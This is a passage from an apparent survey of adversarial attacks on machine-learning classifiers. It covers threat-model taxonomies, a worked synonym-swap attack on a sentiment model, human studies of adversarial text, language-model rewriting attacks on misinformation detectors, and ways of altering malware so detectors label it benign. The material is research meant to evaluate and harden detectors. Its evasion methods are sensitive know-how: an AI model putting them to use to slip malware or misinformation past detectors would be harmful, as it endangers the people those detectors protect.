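Suppose Dana has the detector's entire training set, because its makers used a public dataset, but knows nothing else. Her vector is $(1,0,0,0,0)$. Max has no data but knows from a brochure that the detector is a neural network, so his vector might be $(0,0,0,0.2,0)$. The 0.2 is arbitrary, as Li and colleagues give no formula for $a_4$, but any value above 0 gives the same ranking. Dana is ahead on $a_1$ and Max on $a_4$, so neither outranks the other. Both rank below an attacker who knows both things, $(1,0,0,0.2,0)$. If they build surrogates,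 Dana may choose the wrong kind of model, and Max will have to train his on different files. Only an experiment can show who does better, and the result may differ between detectors.

Such pairs are common. If each number could only be 0 or 1, there would be $2^5 = 32$ possible attackers, 30 of them grey-box. Among all 32, there are $3^5 - 2^5 = 211$ pairs in which one attacker knows everything the other does and more. The black-box or white-box attacker appears in 61 of these, which leaves 150 pairs of grey-box attackers that can be ranked. The 30 grey-box attackers form 435 pairs in total, so the remaining 285, about two-thirds, cannot be ranked. If two papers both report grey-box results, then more often than not neither paper's attacker is stronger than the other's.

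The five numbers still leave out important differences. For example, $a_5$ is 0 whether the limit is ten queries or ten million, and it is the same whether the detector returns scores or labels. Two attackers with $a_1 = 0.5$ may hold different halves of the training set.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat each source of information as an oracle that answers queries and tracks how many remain. One oracle dominates another if the other's answers can be computed efficiently from its own. Scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score, while a label isn't enough to recover the scores. Dominance compares the content of the answers and not the number of queries, so it can't determine whether an attacker with 100 scores is better off than one with 100,000 labels.

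An attacker with more access can always ignore the extra information, so the best possible attack with more access is at least as good as the best with less. Existing attacks do not always follow this order. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to a setting where the target returns its top label and that label's score. The adapted attack clearly beat the best earlier attack for that setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better still at most query counts. Researchers should therefore compare a new attack with older attacks that use less information, as well as with those designed for the same access.

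### Is full knowledge a fair assumption?

Critics of white-box tests say that white-box attackers hardly exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers do not have the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector and that outsiders cannot query it. On this view, defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources and bring little benefit. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that the threat models behind the six most studied attacks all apply in practice, but that researchers often assume more access than attackers would have.

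Real systems also have defences other than the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam protection as four layers, which look in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity, and forbidden content. The neural networks that research papers attack are mostly in the last layer. A spammer who knows one of these networks perfectly still has to get past the other three layers, and usually can't tell which layer blocked a post.

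The best evidence of what attackers actually do is the study of 100 evasive phishing pages mentioned earlier, in which Apruzzese and colleagues counted the tricks on each page. The phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and left the name out on 16. Such tricks take little effort, and phishers have used some of them for decades. But the sample covered one company's detector in one month, and it left out any page that fooled the detector completely. In their slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in the title.

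The main argument for white-box tests is that weaker tests can make a bad defence look good. Some defences interfere with the gradient, so standard attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference and circumvented seven of them with attacks designed to get round this interference.

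Secrecy is also unreliable. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues finding that 41% of mobile apps with machine-learning models did nothing to protect the models. Attackers without gradients may also reach the same result by searching longer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection about real attackers by assuming an attacker who follows much the same procedure as its gradient attack but tries random changes and keeps the best. That is plausible, but whether a live system would allow it depends on how many queries it would take.

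White-box tests suit a defender who wants to know whether a model has a weakness. The defender already has the parameters, so the test needs no special access, and a model that resists a strong attack with full knowledge should also resist weaker attackers. But a 95% success rate in such a test does not mean that 95% of real malware will get through. Estimating that share also requires knowing how many attackers would have the necessary access and find the attack worth the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues accept attackers with perfect knowledge as appropriate for research, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about what companies should spend money on.

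But full knowledge does not guarantee a worst-case test. An attack is weak if it follows a gradient that the defence has spoiled, whatever the attacker knows. Running the same attack at several levels of access would be more informative. Barradas and colleagues did something similar with FlowLens, a system that uses people's traffic to recognise which websites they visit. They began with attackers who did not know FlowLens existed, and when those failed, they gave the attackers more knowledge and capability.

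### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Rosenberg and colleagues divide attackers' goals into three types: harm to integrity, availability and confidentiality. Evasion harms integrity. For availability, Li and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that flags so many harmless files that its owner can't rely on it. Attacks on confidentiality include copying the model and finding out whether a certain person's data is in the training set.

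A stolen copy of a model is an excellent surrogate, so a breach of confidentiality may be preparation for an attack on integrity. Stealing the model can take many queries, however. Suya and colleagues note that DisGUIDE, which copies a model without its training data, uses at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A paper whose attack steals a model and then evades it with five queries per input has to report the queries used in both steps.

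A description of the attacker's goal should cover the whole system as well as the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the software that prepares images for a classifier. The software changed what the picture showed, and the classifier correctly labelled the altered picture. A test of the classifier alone would have found no error, although the attack had succeeded.

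### Targeted and untargeted goals

Within attacks on integrity, most papers distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen one. If the true label is $y$ and the chosen label is $t \neq y$, the conditions are

$$\text{untargeted: } F(x') \neq y, \qquad \text{targeted: } F(x') = t.$$

With $K$ labels, an untargeted attack can succeed by producing any of $K-1$ labels, while a targeted attack must produce one specific label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but not the reverse. Suya and colleagues point out that untargeted attacks are so much easier that their success rates can be too high to show which attack is better.

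With two labels, $K-1$ is 1, so the two conditions coincide. Rosenberg and colleagues observed that this is true of most security classifiers. For a malicious program, both conditions require the label "benign". An attacker would want the detector to flag harmless programs only to make it unusable. A paper on evading a two-class detector therefore needs to start from malicious files that the detector catches and count how many the detector labels benign after the attack modifies them.

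The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks also matters for classifiers that sort malware into families, or groups of related programs. Suppose a classifier has ten family labels and one for "benign". An attacker might want "benign" so that the program can run, or a particular family so that investigators blame someone else. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any of the ten wrong labels, but nine of those still identify the file as malware. If the system blocks every family, those nine don't help an attacker who wants the program to run. The success rate of untargeted attacks on such a classifier is therefore not comparable with an evasion rate on a two-class detector.

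Translation and text generation systems output strings of words, so the number of possible outputs is enormous. A sentence usually has several correct translations, so scoring an untargeted attack requires a rule for how bad a translation must be to count as a failure. Apruzzese and colleagues mention that Pajola and colleagues changed specific characters in a text to make Google Translate mistranslate it. A targeted attack is easier to score because its goal might be to make the output contain a certain name or sentence, which is easy to check.

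Li and colleagues use "targeted" in another sense. Their targeted attacker wants specific malicious files to evade the detector, while an indiscriminate attacker wants as many as possible to evade it, no matter which. This distinction is more useful for malware. At a 30% success rate, a criminal with 1,000 interchangeable files gets about 300 past the detector, but one who needs a specific program to get through will probably fail.

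### What a paper has to state

Another researcher can reproduce a threat model only if the paper gives all of the following:

- **The system:** which parts the researchers tested (the model alone, or also input processing, other detectors and human review), and at what point the attacker's input enters.
- **Internals:** whether the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and any defence, and whether the attack uses gradients.
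- **Features:** how much of the feature set the attacker knows.
- **Data:** which data the attacker has, how much of it is also in the target's training set, and whether the attacker can add to or change that set.
- **Surrogates:** which ones the attacker uses, where they came from, and how long the attack on them runs.
- **Feedback:** whether a query returns a label, the top few scores or all scores, and whether the answer is immediate.
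- **Budget:** the maximum number of queries per input and in total, including those spent on failed attempts and on building surrogates. For gradient attacks, this includes the number of calls to the model.
- **Effort:** the computing time and hardware, and roughly how much skilled human work the attack took.
- **Goal:** which property the attacker wants to harm, which outputs count as success, and whether the attacker needs certain inputs to succeed or just as many as possible.

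## How a text attack works, part by part

Two text attacks with the same threat model can work very differently. One may misspell words while the other replaces them with synonyms, and one may accept a replacement that the other would reject. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) introduced a Python library that builds attacks from four interchangeable parts, so a researcher can change one part without changing the others. The four parts are also useful for describing attacks, even for someone who never runs the software.

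### The four parts

- The **goal function** decides from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded, for example by checking whether the label is now wrong.
- The **transformation** takes a text and produces altered versions of it, for example by swapping one word for a synonym.
- The **constraints** are the yes-or-no tests from the formal definition of an adversarial example, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
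- The **search method** decides which alterations to try and in what order, using the model's answers as a guide.

The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of all altered texts that the attack may use. If $T(x)$ stands for any text that the transformation can make from $x$, and $C_1, \dots, C_m$ are the constraints, the search space is

$$S(x) = \{\, T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) \text{ holds for } j = 1, \dots, m \,\}.$$

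The search method looks in $S(x)$ for a text that satisfies the goal function. Malware attacks have much the same parts, though papers on them use different names.

The library came with 16 published attacks rebuilt from these parts. Five of them show how much the attacks share:

| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swap a word for one with a similar vector | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
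| GeneticAttack | Same as TextFooler | Word similarity, share of words changed, how natural a language model finds the text | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | Swap a word for a synonym from the WordNet database | None | Greedy, most important words first |
| BAE | Swap a word for one that the language model BERT predicts in its place | Sentence similarity | Greedy, most important words first |
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Number of character edits | Greedy, most important words first |

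All 16 attacks also leave stop words, such as "the" and "of", unchanged. Eight use the same greedy search, and five have no constraint apart from the one on stop words. So if PWWS succeeds more often than TextFooler, that may only be because PWWS has fewer constraints.

Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) organised their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, around these parts. They object to surveys that sort complete attacks by granularity, goal or access, because many attacks differ in only one component and a trivial modification can move an attack into another category. Sorting the components avoids this problem.

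### A greedy attack on a six-word review

This example simplifies the TextFooler attack and uses an invented review and numbers. A sentiment classifier assigns the review "Superb acting rescues a thin plot" a 0.90 probability of being positive. It labels a review positive if this probability is at least 0.5. The attacker can see the probability but nothing inside the model.

The attack first submits the original review, which takes one query. To find out which words matter most, it then deletes each word in turn, except the stop word "a", and submits the remaining text.

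| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| rescues | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| acting | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.93 | −0.03 |

That takes five more queries and ranks "superb" as the most important word. The attack then looks up candidate replacements for it. Each candidate must be the same part of speech as "superb" and have a similarity to it of at least 0.7. These checks don't involve the target model, so rejecting a candidate uses no queries.

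| Word | Candidate | Similarity | Same part of speech? | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | excellent | 0.86 | Yes | 0.87 |
| superb | splendid | 0.82 | Yes | 0.71 |
| superb | superbly | 0.88 | No | Rejected |
| superb | lavish | 0.55 | Yes | Rejected |
| rescues | saves | 0.84 | Yes | 0.63 |
| rescues | salvages | 0.79 | Yes | 0.44 |
| rescues | ransoms | 0.58 | Yes | Rejected |

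"Splendid" lowers the probability more than "excellent" does, so the attack keeps it and moves on to "rescues", the next word in the ranking. With "splendid" in place, "salvages" lowers the probability to 0.44, the label flips to negative, and the attack stops. The result is "Splendid acting salvages a thin plot", which a reader would take as the same verdict on the film. The attack uses 10 queries: one for the original, five for the ranking and four for the candidates.

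The similarity threshold affects the outcome even when the search method stays the same. At a threshold of 0.5, the attack could also try "lavish". If that brought the probability down to 0.41, the attack would succeed at the first word, after nine queries, but the review would no longer mean that the acting is good. At a threshold of 0.9, none of the candidates would pass, and the attack would fail unless the other words had closer synonyms.

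### Genetic search

Greedy search is fast because it skips most of the search space. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ possible replacements, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. For a 20-word review with 10 replacements per word, that is about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. The greedy attack fixes the order in which it tries words at the start and never goes back to a word it has replaced. In the example it chose "splendid", although "excellent" might have worked better in combination with a later change.

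A genetic algorithm works on many altered texts at once. GeneticAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, starts with many copies of the review, picks a random word in each, and replaces it with the candidate that lowers the classifier's score most. To make the next generation, it draws pairs of parents, favouring those that came closest to flipping the label, combines each pair's words into a child, and then replaces one more word in the child. For example, the parents "Splendid acting rescues a thin plot" and "Superb acting salvages a thin plot" could be combined into "Splendid acting salvages a thin plot", which is the same text that the greedy attack found.

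This search can find combinations that a greedy one misses, but it uses many more queries. With a population of 60 and two allowed candidates for each word, the first generation alone requires 120 scores, most of which would be repeats in a review this short. TextAttack stores the model's outputs instead of recomputing them, which alone makes the genetic algorithm five times as fast. Query counts from different papers may therefore differ simply because only some include repeats.

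Pushing the score as far as possible tends to damage the text, whichever search an attack uses. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) tracked a greedy attack on four film reviews. As the score improved, the attack replaced more words and the reviews became less similar to the originals. Their own attack, HydraText, pursues three objectives together: fooling the model, replacing few words, and staying similar to the original. It departs slightly from the four-part description because similarity is both a test that a text must pass and something the search tries to increase.

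### Where the replacement words come from

The worked example assumed that synonyms were readily available. In practice, each source of replacements has its own weaknesses, which Roth and colleagues describe in their survey.

A synonym list such as WordNet doesn't show which sense of a word the writer meant, so an attack may replace "film" with a synonym for a thin layer when the writer meant a movie.

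Word-vector models give similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. Similarity usually means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" also appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are close too. TextFooler and GeneticAttack therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Each word still has only one vector, even if it has several senses.

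Some papers set a maximum distance between vectors and others a minimum cosine, which makes their rules look less comparable than they are. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so a minimum cosine of 0.5 is the same rule as a maximum distance of 1, and a minimum cosine of 0.9 is the same as a maximum distance of about 0.45.

The third common source of replacement words is a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts missing words. Its suggestions suit the context and are seldom rare words, and Roth and colleagues judge that the better quality usually outweighs the extra computation. But a word that fits the context may not mean the same as the original. For example, "superb" and "dreadful" both fit in "the acting was ___".

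### What human judges made of the results

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sorted constraints on altered text into four kinds and tested whether two leading attacks of the time, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, met the constraints their developers claimed. For each kind, they gave an example violation made by altering Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

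- **Semantics:** the text should keep its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this.
- **Grammaticality:** the change should not introduce grammatical errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- **Overlap:** the two texts should share most of their characters, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- **Non-suspicion:** a reader should not suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails, because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

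Different attackers need different constraints. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. Someone who shares a pirated PDF only needs to keep it readable, because the people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind. Preserving the meaning of a text doesn't always preserve its correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

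For the test of meaning, Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each one to ten paid judges. The judges rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Morris and colleagues proposed a mean of 4 ("agree") as the threshold. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had instead asked whether two texts were "similar", and people tend to answer yes to that when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. The judges also disagreed considerably, with only about five of the ten choosing the most popular answer on average.

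LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. For example, "a" or "an" appeared before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

To test non-suspicion, judges read a mix of original film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But they mistook altered reviews for originals in 430 of their 1,000 guesses about altered reviews, so TextFooler did better on this test than the 69.2% suggests.

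### Success rates under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then tested how often TextFooler would succeed if its automatic constraints matched the judges' assessments. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole passages, thresholds they chose from further surveys, and added the grammar checker. They kept the search method and named the new attack TFAdjusted. Each target was a BERT classifier.

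| Dataset | TextFooler success | TFAdjusted success | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI (the same task) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% on all five datasets. On Yelp, the mean rating after the change was still slightly below the threshold of 4.

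The rules on meaning caused almost all of the fall in success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed the word-similarity threshold and kept the other rules, the rate rose to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the dataset. Removing the sentence-similarity threshold gave success rates of 22.9% to 45.0%. Removing the grammar checker added less than two percentage points on any dataset.

They concluded that text classifiers were relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time, as long as the altered text had to keep its meaning and grammar. This may slightly overstate the classifiers' robustness. The judges' ratings justified the thresholds on average, but a cutoff based on an average also rejects some replacements that readers would accept. The true rate of valid attacks could therefore be higher than 5% to 15%, though it is still very unlikely to be near 90%, since the judges rated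 TextFooler's own examples so poorly.

### Which search method is better?

In its original paper, TextFooler succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity of at least 0.5, while GeneticAttack required 0.75, so it was unclear whether TextFooler had a better search method or just a looser limit.

Morris and colleagues tested the genetic search and TextFooler's greedy search under the same constraints on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. With TextFooler's loose constraints, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and the greedy search 91.1%. With strict constraints, they succeeded 12.0% and 10.6% of the time. The genetic search did better in both cases, which reversed the published ranking, but it needed far more queries. It averaged 3,226 queries against 77 for the greedy search with the loose constraints, and 4,432 against 27 with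 the strict ones.

The margins are small, however. A difference of 1.4 points on 1,000 reviews is about 14 reviews. Elsewhere in the same paper, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes is 86.6%, not 91.1%. That unexplained 4.5-point gap is larger than the gap between the two search methods. The experiment does establish that TextFooler's published lead came from its lenient constraints.

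Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Searching for a Search Method*. They used three search spaces, each with a different source of replacement words: counter-fitted vectors, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. Every space required the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word and had automatic similarity thresholds of 0.9. The five targets were BERT models trained separately on three datasets (Yelp, Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI) and LSTMs, an older kind of network, trained separately on the first two. Testing each target with each space gave 15 scenarios.

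They also tested search methods that neither original attack had used. Plain greedy search tries every allowed replacement at every position, keeps the best, and repeats. Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts at each step instead of one. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population, like a genetic algorithm, and combines each text with the best version of it so far and with the best text in the population. As a baseline, they ran the importance-ranked attack but replaced words in random order.

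These are their results for BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries in brackets:

| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Importance ranking, by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
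| Beam search, $b=8$ | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The success rate changes by more than 40 points across any row and by less than 25 down any column, so the choice of search space mattered more than the choice of search method on this target. New attacks, however, have usually presented the search method as their main contribution.

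In Yoo and colleagues' tests, the genetic algorithm beat importance ranking by deletion, which is TextFooler's method, in 14 of the 15 scenarios. This supports the reversed ranking that Morris and colleagues found. But the genetic algorithm beat beam search with $b=8$ in only one scenario, while using more queries in 11. It looked good in Morris and colleagues' comparison because they compared it only with a method built for speed.

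Speed matters when the attacker can make only a limited number of queries. Importance ranking needs queries roughly in proportion to $W \times T$, because it goes through the words once. Plain greedy search needs about $W^2 \times T$, because it goes through all the words again after each replacement, and beam search needs $b$ times that. When Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries, importance ranking did best on both sets of reviews at low caps, but the slower methods overtook it as the cap rose. On SNLI, whose sentences are short, the initial ranking often wasn't worth the queries it used. With counter-fitted vectors, plain greedy search averaged 7 queries there and succeeded slightly more often than the deletion ranking, which averaged 22.

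They recommend importance ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise. Particle swarm's average success rate was only 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search's, and it used about six times as many queries. They also ask researchers who claim that a new search method beats an older one to test it in the older method's search space.

Yoo and colleagues relied on automatic similarity scores and did not ask people to read the results. The HowNet column had no threshold on the similarity of individual words, so its very high success rates may include some reviews whose meaning had changed.

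### Later checks with human readers

The largest study of human reactions found that the problem extends beyond two attacks. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a mix of unaltered reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants correctly labeled 88.78% of the unaltered reviews but 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected a computer of changing 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones.

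Participants gave the correct label 85.9% of the time for TextFooler, not significantly less often than for unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from masked language models, they did so only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet readers suspected BAE's texts less often than those of most other attacks. Masked language models seem to produce fluent text that changes the original meaning, which is a serious drawback of the replacements that Roth and colleagues preferred for their quality.

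TextFooler's good result here is consistent with its poor rating from Morris and colleagues' judges, because a review can remain clearly positive while its details change. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants also gave TextFooler a middling 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the original meaning. Keeping the label may be enough when classifying sentiment, but when detecting false news, a changed detail can turn one claim into another.

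The same study found weaknesses in two common automatic safeguards. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who compared them with the originals reported new errors in 40.6%. Limiting the number of replaced words would have helped only partly. Texts with more replacements were less clear and kept less of the original meaning, but the number of replacements had no effect on whether participants gave the correct label. All the texts were English reviews of at most 50 words, and longer or more formal texts might give different results.

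In a 2024 contest on misinformation, participants received trained classifiers and had to produce adversarial examples against them (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). The organisers had people read a sample of the entries. By majority verdict, 318 of the 680 texts (46.8%) kept their meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense, according to the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*. Agreement between readers was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

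Readers gave some of the entries with the best automatic scores the worst ratings. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines beam search with replacements from a masked language model and can also delete words. It succeeded more than 99% of the time by automatic measures. In the contest, readers found that 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of those texts were fact-checking claims altered to fool a RoBERTa model (a relative of BERT) that had already trained on adversarial examples. For that task and model, the automatic score for similarity of meaning was 0.84 out of 1. Fazla and colleagues attribute most of the changed meanings to the masked model and much of the nonsense to the deletions.

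The entry with the best automatic scores did little better. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that readers accepted only 11% of its examples. It explains that the readers judged each example as a whole, so one altered sentence was enough to fail a text whose other sentences were intact. This is a fair description of how the readers' judgments differed from the automatic scores, but the readers' rule seems right for fact-checking, because intact sentences don't help if the altered one contains the claim.

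### Attacks that rewrite text with language models

Large language models are good at paraphrase, but a whole rewrite contains far more changes than an adversarial example needs. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, an attack that usually submits only some of those changes. It has models of one to nine billion parameters rephrase, simplify or change the style of short fragments of text. It then splits each rewrite into separate edits, such as "is resulting in" to "has caused", and applies them by beam search until the label flips. It discards edits that only add or only delete words, because these often come from a phrase that the model moved elsewhere in the sentence, and applying half of such a move damages the meaning.

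TREPAT combines a new transformation with a familiar search. It can replace several words at a time, which the older attacks could not. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion also limited it to 50 queries per text, reasoning that a social media site would block anyone who submitted thousands of versions of one post. Automatic similarity scores had matched human judgement poorly in the 2024 contest, so they had two linguists compare TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival attack and choose which better preserved the meaning. This kind of comparison can show which attack preserves meaning better, but not whether it preserves it well enough.

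The definition of success has stayed the same as the attacks have changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) targets language models that classify text without special training, and it still requires that the altered sentence keep its meaning and that the model mislabel it. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses a language model to write adversarial examples without querying the target. It reports that four human evaluators judged that the texts kept their meaning and read naturally. Four evaluators are too few to establish this, because Dyrmishi and colleagues' much larger study found problems that small evaluations of individual attacks had missed.

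Some papers now use a language model to judge altered texts. *LBA* (2026), which studies attacks limited to a few queries that return only labels, used GPT-4o to assess texts altered by five attacks. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly. Its consistency rate on the altered reviews, meant to show whether they kept their original meaning, was between 60.6% and 66.2%. The five attacks scored between 28% and 38% on fluency.

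Those figures could mean either that the attacks changed the meaning of many reviews or that they fooled GPT-4o along with the target. A language model used as a judge is a classifier too, and it can make the same kind of mistake as the model under attack. Human readers can tell the two cases apart, so a paper that uses a model as judge should at least check a sample of the model's verdicts against those of human readers.

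Few researchers have made such checks a central part of their work. In June 2026, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* described research on how people perceive adversarial text as still limited. Several independent groups have now found good evidence that automatic success rates for attacks that replace single words include many texts that readers would reject. For attacks that rewrite whole phrases, nobody has yet published a study on the scale of Dyrmishi and colleagues', and these attacks may keep the meaning much better.

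## How a malware attack works, part by part

The parts of a text attack correspond to those of a malware attack as follows:

| Part | Text attack | Malware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | The label "benign" |
| Permitted changes | Transformation, such as swapping synonyms | Capability set, such as pieces of harmless code that the attacker can add |
| Validity | Constraints on meaning and grammar | The program still runs and still does its damage |
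| Search | Search method | Strategy |

The validity check differs most between text and malware attacks. Anyone who reads English can judge in seconds whether an altered film review still means the same thing. Researchers have to build an altered program, run it and record what it does to find out whether it still works, and even then they may not be certain.

### From a vector back to a program

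McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *REPLICANT* that the inverse mapping problem, in which a changed feature vector may match no working program, is worse when the attacker removes features than when they add them. To change a 0 to a 1 in Drebin's features, the attacker adds something to the app, such as a permission, which is usually possible. To change a 1 to a 0, the attacker has to remove or hide something the malware may need. For example, malware that makes money by sending text messages needs permission to send them.

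Attackers get around the problem by searching through changes to the program instead of changes to the vector. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, write the search as

$$\min_{t \in \{0,1\}^k} \; s\big(\varphi(h(z,t))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} t_i \leq \lambda.$$

Here $z$ is the original program, and each entry of $t$ records whether the attack makes one of $k$ possible changes. The function $h$ makes the chosen changes, $\varphi$ computes the feature vector, $s$ is the detector's score, and $\lambda$ is the maximum number of changes.

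The attacker still has to predict what each change will do to the vector, and side-effect features make this difficult. This example, adapted from Scano and colleagues, has a detector with three features, whose weights are −0.5, 1 and 1. The malware has only the second feature, so its score is 1. Change A adds the first feature. Change B hides the second feature, but it also happens to add the third. An attacker who ignores side effects would choose B, expecting the score to fall by 1. A matrix $E$, with one column for each change, gives the real effects:

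$$w^\top E = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Change A lowers the score by 0.5, and change B does nothing.

Side effects in real apps can be much larger than this. In one case that Scano and colleagues examined, an attack meant to add a single web address to an app copied in the entire class that contained the address, along with a stand-in for Android's telephony class. They also measured the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which copies code from benign apps. Against Drebin, that attack allowed for an average of 5.0 changed features but changed 20.7, because the software that inserted the code also added its dependencies. DroidBreaker, Scano and colleagues' own attack, makes smaller changes and altered an average of 1.0 features against Drebin.

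Pierazzi and colleagues argued that attackers generally can't work out a matrix like $E$ in advance, even for Drebin. Scano and colleagues worked one out for Drebin by matching the names of features with the names of the things they changed. Their method depends on features having recognisable names, so it would not work for a network such as MalConv, which takes raw bytes.

### Four conditions for a real attack

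Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions that an attack on real programs should meet:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can actually make the changes to a program.
- **Preserved semantics:** the altered program still does what the original did.
- **Plausibility:** the altered program looks realistic to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** a simple clean-up before classification, such as deleting code that can never run, does not undo the attack.

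Scano and colleagues accept the first two conditions but reject plausibility and robustness to preprocessing as strict requirements. On plausibility, they argue that fooling a detector and fooling a human analyst are different goals. They also note that Pierazzi and colleagues never showed their altered apps to analysts, so the claim that copied code looks natural is untested. On preprocessing, they argue that finding code that never runs is difficult and error-prone, and that no machine-learning malware detector yet includes such a step.

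The argument about plausibility is convincing for malware that only has to pass an automatic scan, but weaker where people review the apps that a detector is unsure about. As with text, the right constraint depends on the attacker's situation. The argument about preprocessing is mostly about current practice, and defenders could soon add a clean-up step. Such a defence might also cause false alarms. In *PhantomCall* (2026), which attacks Windows detectors, simple structural checks caught all of the altered programs but also flagged between 9.5% and 17.4% of harmless ones.

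### Adding, transplanting and hiding

The least disruptive change is to add content that the program never uses, such as an extra permission, a web address or a function that nothing calls. Static detectors treat these as features. The program should still work because the malware's original code is unchanged.

Unused content can't evade a detector that monitors programs as they run, so *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) adds calls to system functions that run without interfering with the malware's own work. PhantomCall also adds code that runs, using small functions that don't affect what the program does. These functions alter the call graph, a map of which functions call which others, because some static detectors use that graph as their input.

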